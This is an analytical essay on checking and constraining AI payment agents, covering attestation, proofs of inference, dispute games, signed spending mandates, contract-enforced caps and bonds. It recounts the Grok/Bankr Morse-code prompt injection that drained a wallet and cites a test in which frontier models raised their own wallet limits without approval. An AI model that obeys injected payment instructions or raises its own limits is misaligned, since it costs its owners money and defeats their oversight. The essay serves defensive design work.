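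AgentValve would reduce the damage in this example. Each good report adds only the amount of that payment to the seller's trust, so 300 ten-cent sales would add at most \$30 to whatever trust the seller had bought on entry. The twenty customers could not all have sent it \$500. But earned trust doesn't expire, so a seller with \$10,000 of satisfactory sales could still take up to \$10,000 at once.

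Reviews are therefore most useful for payments about as large as the sales they describe. If a seller's largest well-reviewed sale was \$130, the cooperative would do better to pay for its month of computing time in four weekly installments of \$125 than to send \$500 in advance.

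## Proving which program acted

Smaller installments limit how much a seller can take, but the cooperative still can't tell whether the software it is about to pay is the software that earned the seller's reviews. The cooperative has the same problem with its own agent, because the firm may have tested one model in February and installed a cheaper one in March.

The cooperative would like to check that a particular model and harness, given a particular input, produced this transaction, and that nobody else could have signed it. A signature on the ledger shows only that someone or something used the private key. As long as the firm keeps that key on its server, an employee could have made the payment by hand. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) makes the same point about digital credentials in general, which an agent can present correctly while running a compromised model.

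Engineers try to establish which program acted by using protected hardware or mathematical proofs, or by letting outsiders rerun the computation and rewarding them for finding errors.

### Protected hardware

The protected hardware that can hold a wallet's key, usually called a trusted execution environment, can also issue an attestation, which is a signed statement about which program it loaded. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes the procedure for AI agents. If the firm used it to protect a wallet, it would go roughly like this:

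1. The firm publishes the program's source code. The treasurer, or an expert the treasurer hires, reads the code, compiles it and computes the hash that the hardware should report.
2. The hardware loads the program into encrypted memory and hashes what it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
3. The program generates a private key inside the hardware and never releases it.
4. The program requests an attestation. The hardware signs a document that contains the measurement and a hash of any data the program supplies, in this case the new public key. The signing key has a certificate that leads back to the chip's manufacturer or, in some systems, to the cloud company.
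5. The treasurer checks the signature, compares the measurement with the expected one, works out the ledger address from the public key, and sends the money there.

From then on, a signature from that address means the measured program signed, because nothing else has the key. For a single purchase, the program can also request an attestation that includes a hash of the input and output, so an auditor can later match the payment to the quotes the agent received.

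A smart contract can do the treasurer's checking. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) describes a contract that holds the money and accepts a payment request only with a valid attestation, or only from keys on a list. The paper also mentions agents on the ledger NEAR that run on several protected machines, all of which have to sign. That helps if different companies keep the machines, but much less if one company keeps them all.

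The method adds little computation, because the hardware runs the program more or less as usual and signs a short document. The cooperative has to trust the manufacturer's design and signing keys, and whoever read the code. It also has to check what the measurement covers. If the harness runs in protected hardware but calls a closed model over the internet, the attestation covers only the harness. Even if the reply came from the model company's server, the attestation doesn't show which model wrote it. An open model can also run in protected hardware, on graphics processors that support it, and the measurement can then cover the weights.

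### The broken protections of 2025

In 2025, several groups of researchers broke these protections on machines they had physical access to. The last of the attacks, TEE.fail, came out in October and worked against current Intel and AMD products. According to SecurityWeek, it also broke attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, which relies on Intel and AMD chips.

Someone who extracts a machine's attestation key can sign a valid statement that a program is running in protected hardware when it isn't. The treasurer's checks would all pass, even though the firm could have had the wallet's private key all along.

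The manufacturers did not treat this as a fault they had to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that such physical attacks remain out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a reply to a related attack, says that the company plans no mitigations because the attack falls outside its published threat model. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a real fix requires changes to the processor's memory encryption, so existing chips will stay vulnerable. It also notes that the attacks require physical access, which makes machines in a guarded data centre harder to attack.

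That reply is reasonable if the danger is a remote intruder. It doesn't help the cooperative much, because the cooperative wants to check the firm, and a firm that keeps the machine in its own office has all the physical access it needs. The cooperative should therefore insist on a machine in the data centre of a cloud company with no ties to the firm, and have the cloud company confirm that the machine is there. The guarantee then depends on the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company's guards. Neither has much reason to steal 10,000 dollars, though a fund with 100 million dollars might need to worry more about a bribed technician.

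### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Inference means running a trained model on an input. A proof of inference is a file showing that particular weights, the numbers a model learned in training, turned a given input into a given output. It requires no trust in a chip. Allen and colleagues describe the usual pattern, in which the operator first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint such as a Merkle root. For each request, the operator runs the model and computes a proof. Anyone can then check the proof against the commitment, the input and the output without having the weights. If the proof also reveals nothing about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

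Most of a model's work is computing very long sums of products, and many systems prove these with a method called sumcheck. A sum of four terms can show how it works. Let $g(x,y) = 2x + y + 3xy$, with $x$ and $y$ each 0 or 1. The terms are 0, 1, 2 and 6, and the prover claims they add up to 9.

1. The prover sends the line $s(x) = g(x,0) + g(x,1) = 7x + 1$. The verifier checks that $s(0) + s(1) = 1 + 8 = 9$.
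2. The verifier picks a random number for $x$, say 5, and computes $s(5) = 36$. The prover sends $t(y) = g(5,y) = 10 + 16y$, and the verifier checks that $t(0) + t(1) = 10 + 26 = 36$.
3. The verifier picks a random $y$, say 3, and computes $t(3) = 58$. It then works out $g(5,3)$ directly, which is also 58.

A prover who falsely claimed a total of 10 would have to send a different line in the first step. Two different lines cross at most once, so unless the verifier happened to pick the crossing point, the prover would be left with a false claim about a sum with fewer terms, which the verifier would catch in the last step. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of $2^n$ terms takes $n$ rounds.

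In a real proof, the final value depends on the weights, so the prover opens the commitment at that one point. A hash of the messages so far replaces the verifier's random picks, which turns the exchange into a file anyone can check later. For steps that aren't sums, such as turning scores into probabilities, the proof uses tables of permitted inputs and outputs.

The prover has to do an enormous amount of work to produce a proof that the verifier can check with little. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives several reasons, including that proofs use exact arithmetic on large integers, which AI chips were not designed for, and that the prover has to account for every intermediate value. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the number of committed values at about 600 billion for one pass of 16,384 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters. Tokens here are the short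 pieces of text that a model reads and writes, not tokens on a ledger.

### The largest models proved by 2026

Proving times have fallen quickly. In 2024, the zkLLM system took more than 13 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which it had tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, had taken 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with that model. At FlashProve's average rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

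| System | Parameters in the model | Work proved | Proving time on one graphics processor | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Under 0.2 MB |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | About 220 seconds | 19 MB per request |

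The three systems ran on different processors, so the times aren't directly comparable. Proving still takes far more processor time than running the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives an overhead of about 72 times the usual processor time, and Solberg gives 41 to 50 times for Sable.

The cost in money is less alarming. Solberg estimates that proving a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. If each of the 42 March payments took ten such requests, the proofs would cost about \$27, less than 1% of the 3,980 spent. But for a typical 14-cent agent payment, one proof would cost almost half as much as the purchase.

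The limits on what these proofs cover matter more than the price. FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than an agent needs to read a few suppliers' web pages. According to Solberg, its proof checks only the next token after the text by default, and an optional setting checks a whole reply by a looser standard. The default check can't cover a whole payment instruction, which contains dozens of tokens. Sable covers the whole reply and handles up to 16,384 tokens, but its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and roughly 19,000 of them would reveal the model's weights. It therefore suits open models, whose weights are already public.

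Both systems also prove an integer version of the model, because ordinary inference rounds its numbers in ways that are hard to prove. Sable's integer version of the 32-billion-parameter model agrees with the ordinary version on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. The proof is valid only if the firm runs the integer version, so any tests of the agent should use that version too.

### Cheaper checks and a thief's small change

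*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the integer version by checking a random sample of the model's ordinary calculations. It is designed to catch companies that save money by secretly serving a cheaper model. At its default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every response and still pass. Someone buying text can tolerate this, since a provider gains little by swapping a few words.

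A thief needs to change much less than 50% of a response. In a response of 1,000 tokens, the recipient's address might take up 30, or 3%. Song lists small tampering with the output among the attacks the system doesn't prevent. If the threshold were lowered from 50% to 10%, a proof would take about 6.6 times as much computation, and a 3% change would still go undetected.

In another family of checks, the prover reveals one randomly chosen path of calculations through the network. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 5.8 milliseconds to commit to all the intermediate values, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof with a model of 7 billion parameters. Allen and colleagues say that such checks protect strongly against a provider that substitutes another model. The main concern for an agent with a wallet is a provider that fabricates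 the calculations, and they say that protecting against this is still an open research problem.

Even a complete proof of inference does not show who signed the payment. If the firm keeps the private key in a file, it can sign without producing a proof. A forum discussion, *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, proposes keeping the key on the user's own phone or laptop, which signs only after checking the proof. One reply suggests replacing the key with a smart contract that pays whenever a proof is valid.

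The treasurer's laptop could do the first version today, since checking a FlashProve proof takes about 21 seconds on a single processor thread. Checking in a contract is harder, because thousands of computers would have to process a 19 MB file. The laptop or contract must also check that the transaction matches the model's text. Otherwise the harness could attach a valid proof of "pay supplier A" to a payment to someone else.

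### Re-execution and dispute games

The third method produces no proof unless someone objects. The firm posts a result and a bond, and anyone who re-runs the work and gets a different result can challenge it. A smart contract can't run a large model to see who is right, but it can find the first step on which the two sides disagree and run only that step. A dispute goes like this:

1. The firm locks its bond and posts the result, with a commitment to the state of the computer's memory after every step.
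2. A challenge window opens. A challenger locks its own bond and posts a different result with its own commitment.
3. The two sides agree on the starting state and disagree on the final one. The contract asks for states in between and keeps narrowing the range until one step is left.
4. The contract runs that step. The side that got it wrong loses its bond.

In the Ethereum forum's discussion of ERC-8004, a developer describes such a service, AgentChain, which splits the disputed range eight ways in each round. The two sides compare the states at the seven dividing points, and the first mismatch shows which eighth contains the error. With 4 billion steps, 500 million are left after one round and 62.5 million after two. In general the number of rounds is the smallest $r$ for which $8^r$ is at least the number of steps:

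$$8^{10} \approx 1.07 \text{ billion} \;<\; 4 \text{ billion} \;\le\; 8^{11} \approx 8.59 \text{ billion},$$

so it takes 11 rounds. Splitting in half each time would take 32. Eight-way splitting is quicker but needs more data, since each side reveals seven states per round, or 77 in all, instead of 32.

A language model with 32 billion parameters performs about 64 billion arithmetic operations per token, or about 64 trillion for 1,000 tokens, which is far more than four billion steps. The larger computation would add only five rounds to a dispute, for a total of 16. The main obstacle is the bookkeeping before any dispute starts. Allen and colleagues explain that the systems already in use on ledgers update a Merkle tree every time the program writes to memory, which is far too slow for a model. Newer designs work with larger units, such as a whole matrix multiplication, but the contract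 may be unable to run the disputed unit, so someone else has to judge it.

### Why two honest machines can disagree

A dispute game relies on two honest runs giving exactly the same result. Computers usually store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, with three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

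A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and sometimes the other requests it is handling. Because each addition is rounded, a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and so the rest of its output. Two machines that run the same model correctly might then choose different suppliers, and one of their owners would lose a bond.

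Allen and colleagues describe two ways to verify a calculation when different chips can give slightly different results. Verde fixes the order of the operations so that all chips give identical results. TAO lets each machine calculate as usual and accepts a result if it lies within a tolerance measured in advance for each type of operation. If one operation is disputed, TAO settles it by checking the result against a theoretical limit on rounding error or by having a committee repeat the calculation. I would choose Verde for a payment agent even though fixing the order is somewhat slower, because a tolerance lets a dishonest firm alter results slightly, which can change close decisions.

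Re-execution needs only one honest challenger, but that challenger must have the model's weights and input, money for a bond, and an incentive to check. Nobody outside the model company can re-run a closed model. If the firm never cheats, challengers earn nothing and may stop checking, which would let the firm cheat undetected. The cooperative could solve this by re-running the model itself on a random sample of purchases.

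The delay is a bigger problem. AgentChain's challenge window lasts 24 hours, or up to 48 when the ledger is busy. Since a settled payment can't be reversed, the contract has to hold the money until the window closes. A supplier of computing time might wait a day for \$500, but nobody will wait that long for the ten cents a weather file costs.

For now, the cooperative's best choice is therefore protected hardware in an independent data centre. It can cover both the harness and an open model, without adding a day's delay or a 19 MB file to a purchase.

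### A person behind an attested agent

If the firm moves the agent into such hardware, with a key that never leaves it, the attestation will be valid and the firm cannot sign anything itself. An employee can still type a message to the agent: "Our usual supplier has moved. Pay 190 to this address." If the program follows instructions from the firm, it will make the payment. A person will have chosen that payment, even though the measured program ran and nobody else used the key.

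Nobody could confirm that the trading agents Yu and colleagues studied acted independently of human traders. Attestation could show that only the program can sign an agent's transactions, but it would not rule out a trader telling the program what to buy.

The remedy is to include the inputs in the claim. The published code could accept instructions only if the treasurer has signed them, and could fetch quotes over connections that identify the supplier's website. The auditor could then read the code and see that it would not accept an employee's message. But the firm still runs the machine's network connection, so it can delay a cheap supplier's quote until the agent has bought from an expensive one. If the firm secretly owns a supplier, it can also put text on that supplier's website to mislead the model.

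The firm can also try again until it likes the answer. Models usually pick their words partly at random. If the agent chooses the firm's favourite supplier 10% of the time, and the firm can restart it and discard unwanted results before they reach the ledger, the chance of getting that supplier at least once in 20 runs is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%.$$

The firm could run the program repeatedly and show only the run it wanted, and every run would be genuine. Solberg's system addresses this by deriving the random choices from a number that the client supplies, so repeated runs on the same input give the same output. The treasurer could supply such a number for each purchase. The firm could still vary the input slightly between runs, which is another reason to fix where the inputs come from.

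The claim that an agent is autonomous can be checked only in a narrow form: that one particular program alone can sign, that it takes instructions only from specified parties, and that it reads data only from specified sources. These checks do not establish whether anyone influences those sources.

### The right to update

Any change to the code, even a corrected spelling mistake, changes the measurement. This helps detect a swapped model, but software needs repairs. If the old program can never transfer its key, a serious fault could leave 6,020 dollars at an address that only faulty software controls. If the program transfers the key to any approved new version, whoever decides on updates can, in effect, spend the balance. If the firm decides, for example, it can approve a version that sends all the money to itself.

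It is better to hold the money in a smart contract that lists the measurements it accepts and lets the treasurer change the list. The firm proposes version 2 and publishes its source code, someone reviews the code, and the treasurer adds the new measurement after a waiting period. The treasurer must also remove version 1's measurement. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of an attestation depends partly on how up to date the reference list is. If the list still includes a version with a known fault, the firm can go back to that version and exploit it.

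An attestation describes what the hardware loaded at launch. If the program then downloads its instructions or model from the firm's website, the firm can change them without updating the program or changing its measurement. The auditor should look for this when reading the code, and ask the firm to put hashes of the weights and standing instructions inside the measured program and have the program reject anything that doesn't match.

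Measurements could also make reviews more informative. If each review recorded the measurement of the program that did the work, a customer could ignore reviews of earlier versions. ERC-8004's validation registry could store the results of checking these measurements if people started using it.

### Verified, safe and sensible

Proving which program acted does not show that the program is sound. An attested agent may have a fault that makes it send money to any address given in instructions on a web page, and the attestation will still correctly show that this program ran. *Proof-of-Guardrail* attests that a guardrail, a filter meant to stop harmful output, ran when the agent produced its response, but the attestation does not show how well the guardrail works.

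Verification makes tests more useful because an attestation or a weight commitment lets the treasurer confirm that the version the testers used is the one that now holds the money. A dishonest supplier will still look for a situation that the testers didn't think of.

The agent's reasons are harder to verify. Suppose the model writes that it paid 85 because that was the lowest quote, when another approved supplier had offered 60. A proof of inference can show that the committed weights produced that sentence from the input they received. Perhaps the quote of 60 never reached the model, so the sentence is false but the choice was sensible. Song lists the truth of outside tools' results among the things a proof doesn't cover. Or perhaps the model received the quote, ignored it, and wrote a convenient explanation. The hashed input would let an auditor tell these two cases apart, but not determine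 why the model ignored the cheaper quote.

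## Authorization, spending limits and recourse

An auditor who can prove which program made a payment, and from what input, still doesn't know whether the program was allowed to make it or who should cover the loss if it wasn't. An agent's keys and code determine which payments it can make, but its permission to make them depends on what its principal agreed to. Who covers a loss depends on contracts, the law and any money locked up beforehand. The firm has the agent's key, so it could take the remaining 6,020 stablecoins, but the cooperative never allowed that and would have to recover the money from the firm, in court if necessary.

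### A loss in May 2026

On May 4, 2026, an attacker on the social network X tricked two AI agents into sending 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet on Base, according to *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in the OECD's log of AI incidents. The agents were the chatbot Grok and a bot from the company Bankr that makes ledger transactions for X users. The attacker sent a message in Morse code, Grok issued a transfer instruction, and Bankr's bot acted on it. The tokens were worth \$150,000 to \$200,000, according to the entry.

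BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing \$150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr's explanation that every X account interacting with its service automatically gets a wallet, and that whoever controls the account controls the wallet. The wallet could therefore make the payment, and no smart contract failed, but the only "permission" for the payment was a chatbot's output. Bankr also says it holds neither the wallet nor its keys, but the article reports that Bankr signed and sent the transfer. Both statements could be accurate if another company's wallet service signs at Bankr's request. In that case, at least three companies would have had a part in the payment without any of them deciding to make it.

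ThreatCluster's *AI Exploit Drains \$175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection* reports that the attacker returned about 80% of the money after being identified and contacted, which would leave a loss of roughly \$35,000. ThreatCluster collects news from other outlets, so the figure is uncertain. If it is right, most of the money was recovered because someone identified the attacker. A list of permitted recipients would have stopped the transfer, and a daily cap would have made it much smaller.

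### Signed permissions

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes a way for a person to give an agent a permission that outsiders can check. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. One token identifies the user and another the agent. The user then signs a third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when. A supplier that receives an order can check the signature and see the limits before accepting.

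Ordinary software can apply those limits only if they are precise. The treasurer might write, "Buy what we need from our usual suppliers, but nothing extravagant." A model may interpret "extravagant" differently from the treasurer, and an attacker may manipulate the model's interpretation. South and colleagues therefore suggest that a model translate the sentence into a structured rule, such as "pay only these six addresses, at most 200 a day, until 31 March", and that the person review the rule before it takes effect. They concede that a reviewer can miss a mistranslation. People also start approving without reading when a system asks for confirmation too often.

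Google's Agent Payments Protocol, known as AP2, applies signed permissions to shopping. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, announced that Google had contributed AP2 to its standards work. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls a signed permission a mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers the payment. Either can be open, meaning that it sets limits for a future purchase, or closed, meaning that it describes one exact purchase. If the treasurer wanted the agent to buy data unsupervised, AP2 would work roughly like this:

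1. The agent drafts open mandates that set a maximum amount, a list of permitted suppliers and an expiry time.
2. A screen that runs ordinary code rather than a model shows these limits to the treasurer, who signs. The mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the agent's private key.
3. The agent chooses a purchase, and the supplier signs a description of it. The agent then signs closed mandates that contain a hash of that description. The closed payment mandate must also name the recipient and the amount.
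4. The supplier and the payment provider check that the closed mandates fit the open ones. If they do, the payment goes ahead and both return signed receipts.

The treasurer can also skip the open mandates and sign each finished purchase. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together show what each party agreed to. AP2 leaves the dispute process to others.

Open mandates are weakest at limiting total spending. AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes a budget limit, but enforcing it requires a record of what the agent has already spent. Suppose the budget is 200 and the agent asks two payment providers for 150 each at the same time. If the providers don't share a running total, both approve and the agent spends 300. AP2 forbids agents to reuse an open mandate while an earlier request is pending, but it also treats the agent as a potential attacker, and an attacker would ignore that rule. EMVCo,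 which manages the technical specifications for card payments, suggests in a draft framework that cumulative budgets may need a shared record of what the customer authorized. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving each amount against the limit before issuing a single-use permission.

Agents can also exceed a budget when they pass their permissions to other agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes credentials that use cryptography to prevent an agent from giving another agent broader permissions than its own. But if the purchasing agent passes its limit of 200 to each of three helpers, together they can spend 600 without any of them exceeding that limit, so they also need a shared limit on their total spending.

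### What an approval has to name

Suppose the treasurer has to approve every purchase above 100, and the firm's log contains the line "Purchase 17: approved". The entry would be the same whether the firm paid the 110 that the treasurer approved for a familiar supplier, or used that approval to pay 190 to an address the treasurer had never seen.

According to Zhao and colleagues, where a policy requires a person to approve each action, the approval must name the details that determine what the action does, and someone other than the agent and its operator must record the approval. For a payment, those details are the recipient and the amount. If the independent records lack either detail for even one payment, an auditor can never find the claim "a person approved every payment" supported.

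The approval should identify the recipient by ledger address, since a firm could attach a supplier's name to any address. It also needs a unique identifier, such as a serial number, or the firm could use one approval of 190 for two payments of 190.

AP2's closed payment mandates name the recipient and the amount, but the protocol accepts signatures from approved agent providers as well as from users. If the firm were an approved provider, it could sign the mandate meant to limit it. The cooperative should require the treasurer's own signature. A simple way to do this is a smart contract that pays only when both the agent and the treasurer have signed the same transaction. The approval then contains the exact address and amount, and the ledger's validators record it.

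A person could approve all 42 March payments this way, though it would be tedious. If an agent makes thousands of ten-cent purchases, a person would need to approve them in batches, for example up to 50 payments to one weather service this week. Zhao and colleagues accept such batches and warn that approving actions one at a time may encourage people to go along with whatever the machine suggests. Even a good record can't show what the person understood.

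### Limits that a contract enforces

A signed permission restrains an agent only if it is checked before the money moves. The validators of a public ledger check the signature and the balance, but not the permission. If the agent's key can sign transfers directly, a payment that violates the permission will still go through. The agent's owner can prevent this by moving the money into a smart contract that enforces the limits.

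*ERC-8196* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) defines a standard interface for contracts that enforce an owner's limits on an agent, on Ethereum and similar ledgers. It began in March 2026 and is now final. The owner registers a policy that names the agent, the permitted kinds of action, the contracts it may use, a maximum per transaction and an expiry date. The agent signs each request, and the contract rejects any that don't fit the policy. The owner can revoke the policy at any time.

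A stablecoin wallet can meet the standard without effectively limiting what an agent spends. The standard requires a maximum per transaction, but the daily maximum is optional. With only a limit of 100 per payment, an agent could empty the cooperative's 6,020 in 61 payments. Both limits are also set in Ethereum's own currency, which a stablecoin payment usually doesn't move. The payment is instead a message to the stablecoin's contract that specifies the recipient and amount. A wallet that applied the limits literally would count a payment of 10,000 USDC as zero. The list of permitted contracts wouldn't help, because it would contain USDC's contract, not the recipient. The standard doesn't require wallets to read the recipient and amount from the message, so the cooperative would have to choose one that does.

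Another field sets the maximum risk score an agent may have, where a low score means low risk. The contract must reject scores above this limit, but the field's name contains "min". A developer who relied on the name would reject the safest agents and admit riskier ones.

Suppose the cooperative finds a wallet that counts stablecoins correctly, caps spending at $L$ a day and pays only listed suppliers. If the treasurer notices a problem and revokes the agent's permission after $d$ days, the loss is at most $L \times d$, or 1,400 for a cap of 200 and a delay of seven days. But if the contract's day starts at midnight, a theft that runs from noon on Monday to noon on the following Monday falls on eight of the contract's days, and the loss can reach 1,600. The agent can also spend 200 just before midnight and 200 just after. A contract that adds up spending over the previous 24 hours avoids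 both problems. Slow revocation also raises the bound, to 1,800 if the treasurer discovers the theft after seven days but needs two more to find a second person to sign.

A spending cap works only if changes to it are controlled. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models in a controlled test often raised their own wallet limits without human approval. The treasurer should therefore make sure the agent cannot raise limits. A waiting period for increases also helps, because it gives the treasurer time to cancel any that nobody requested. Reductions should take effect immediately.

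### Purchases that a cap allows

Allen and colleagues distinguish rules that constrain an agent beforehand from mechanisms that detect and interrupt bad behaviour afterwards. They argue that reputation alone is too slow because an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm. That is a good reason to put simple rules in a contract, but a contract can apply only rules about data available to it.

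| Event | Rule in a smart contract | Check by the treasurer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to spend 500 in one day | The contract rejects the excess | The treasurer finds it after the money has gone |
| The agent tries to pay an unlisted address | The contract rejects the payment | The treasurer finds it after the money has gone |
| The agent pays 85 when another supplier had quoted 60 | The contract allows it | The treasurer can find it in the suppliers' records |
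| The agent buys a file that nobody needs | The contract allows it | A member may notice |
| The agent needs 250 for an urgent and sensible purchase | The contract rejects the payment | The treasurer would have accepted it |

An agent that spent 190 a day on useless data from a listed supplier would waste 5,890 in March without breaking a rule. If the firm secretly owned that supplier, it would profit from the waste. A lower cap would reduce the loss, but the agent's ordinary spending in March averaged about 128 a day, and a cap close to that would block useful purchases on busy days. Separate caps for each supplier would be more precise, but the contract still couldn't check whether the data was any good.

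A cap may also fail to cover promises to pay. If the agent orders computing time on credit, no money leaves the contract until the bill arrives. On Ethereum, a stablecoin holder can authorize another address to withdraw tokens later. An agent that can grant such an authorization can get around a cap that counts only the contract's own transfers, so the contract should either count authorizations as spending or forbid them.

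Allen and colleagues also describe circuit breakers, which suspend an agent's permissions when it suddenly spends much faster than usual or departs from its declared behaviour. The cooperative could set its contract to stop all payments after the tenth in one day, until the treasurer restarts them. This would interrupt a runaway fault within hours, but it would not stop an agent that overpays once a day.

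### The size of a bond

A bond gives the firm a reason not to cheat even where no rule prevents it. The firm locks up an amount $B$ before the contract starts and gets it back at the end unless someone shows misconduct. Suppose the firm could gain $G$ by cheating and would keep that gain even if caught, which is realistic when nobody can reverse the payment. Let $p$ be the probability that it loses the bond if it cheats. Its expected profit from cheating is then $G - pB$, compared with zero from honesty. Cheating doesn't pay if

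$$G - pB \le 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad B \ge \frac{G}{p}.$$

If the caps limit the gain to 1,400 and the firm would lose its bond 70% of the time, the bond must be at least 1,400 / 0.7 = 2,000. At exactly 2,000 the firm is indifferent, so a cautious customer would ask for a little more.

A bond of 1,400 would repay the cooperative whenever it could prove the theft, but would not deter the firm, which would gain 1,400 for certain and lose 0.7 × 1,400 = 980 on average. Even a bond of 2,000 would not always repay the cooperative, which would get nothing in the 30% of cases where it couldn't prove the theft.

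Other things can change the required amount:

- If the cooperative could also take back the stolen money whenever it proved a theft, the firm would profit only in the other 30% of cases. The condition becomes $(1-p)G \le pB$, and a bond of 600 would be enough.
- If proof of cheating would also cost the firm future profits worth 600, that loss acts as part of the penalty and the bond can fall to 1,400.
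- If one bond covers 50 customers and the firm can rob them all in the same week, the gain is 70,000 and the bond must be 100,000. A customer should therefore ask who else has a claim on the bond.

The formula also assumes that the bond keeps its value. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents put up cryptocurrency as collateral for the damage they may cause. If an operator put up a token it had issued, the token's price would probably collapse once misconduct became known. Stablecoins are safer for the customer. Locking up 2,000 in stablecoins for a year would cost the operator about 100 if it could otherwise earn 5% on the money, and it would presumably add that to its fee.

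### Unprovable misconduct and mistaken penalties

Bonds work badly against misconduct that rarely leaves proof. Suppose the firm takes a kickback of 25 on each of 40 purchases, for a gain of 1,000, and the probability $p$ that it loses its bond is only 2%. To deter this, the bond would have to be 1,000 / 0.02 = 50,000, five times what the cooperative deposited. A sensible operator would refuse. It would be cheaper to raise $p$, for instance by comparing the firm's prices with those of suppliers that the treasurer found independently.

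A payment that visibly breaks a rule on the ledger is the easiest misconduct to prove, but a smart contract that can detect such a payment could usually have blocked it. Bonds are therefore most useful for questions that need outside evidence, such as whether the agent ignored a cheaper quote. A person or panel has to decide these questions, except in the few disputes that a contract can settle by rerunning a computation.

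Honest firms will sometimes lose their bonds by mistake. A supplier's clock may be wrong, or the treasurer may have lost an old version of the approved list. If an honest firm loses its bond with probability $q$, honesty has an expected cost of $qB$. Cheating is unattractive only if $G - pB \le -qB$, which gives

$$B \ge \frac{G}{p-q}.$$

With $q$ at 5%, the bond rises from 2,000 to about 2,154. The cost to the honest firm is a bigger problem. If it faces that 5% risk every month, it loses about 108 a month on average, more than the 100 it earns from the contract, so it would turn the work down. With $q$ at 1%, the bond would be about 2,029 and the average monthly loss about 20. A high rate of mistakes could drive away honest firms and leave those that expect to profit by cheating.

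Both sides can also manipulate the decision. The cooperative has a reason to make false accusations if it decides the case and keeps the bond, and the firm has a reason to lose records if missing evidence always works in its favour. A neutral person can decide the case instead, and the contract can require that evidence clearly contradict a claim before the firm forfeits the whole bond. The contract can also set a smaller, separate penalty for losing any record the firm promised to keep. Zhao and colleagues similarly treat a lost log as a separate finding.

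### Who answers in law

Gong writes that a human or an institution remains the legal principal behind an agent's transactions, even when software carries them out. The contract between the cooperative and the firm should settle most questions. If the firm promised that the agent would pay only listed suppliers, the cooperative can claim for breach of that promise without proving why the agent broke it.

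Suppliers, however, may never have seen that contract. South and colleagues discuss the doctrine of apparent authority, under which a principal may be responsible for an agent's actions if an outsider reasonably believed that the principal had authorized them. If the cooperative tells a supplier that the agent handles its orders, and the agent then orders 500 of computing time, the cooperative might have to pay even if it had privately limited the agent to 200. A delegation token that states the limit would make it harder for the supplier to claim it reasonably believed the order was authorized. Courts developed the doctrine for human agents, and South and colleagues consider it uncertain how it will apply to AI.

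They also cite a case in which Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot had given a customer. The airline lost because the chatbot was part of its website. That reasoning would make it hard for a company to treat its software as a separate party. But the case concerned wrong information from one company's own tool, so it gives little guidance on how to divide a loss among a principal, an operator, a model supplier and a wallet service.

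The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted, may let a person undo a transaction if they made a mistake while dealing with an automated system that offered no reasonable way to correct it. This could help a customer who mistypes an order in an automated shop, but it is much less clear that it would help the cooperative when its own agent makes the mistake.

Evidence will often decide such cases, and the law is beginning to require some AI systems to be able to record it. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act says high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao and colleagues, this duty applies from December 2, 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. An agent that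 buys weather data probably falls outside both groups, but one that decides which people get loans could fall within the first. Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim, so a system could comply and still leave an auditor with only the operator's own log.

### Insurance and refunds

A victim who wins a claim recovers nothing if the firm has no money. *The Agent Economy* proposes requiring agents to carry liability insurance, with premiums based on reputation, safety certificates and past performance. The insurer would compensate the victim, then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The paper offers no data on what such policies would cost.

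If the chance of a 1,400 loss were 2% a year, the expected claim would be 28 a year, and the premium would be somewhat higher to cover the insurer's costs. A fault that affects many customers at once is harder to insure. Allen and colleagues note that different AI models tend to fail in similar ways. If the same malicious web page tricked the agents of 10,000 customers into losing 1,400 each, the insurer would owe 14 million. An insured firm might also take less care, so the policy should require it to pay part of each loss.

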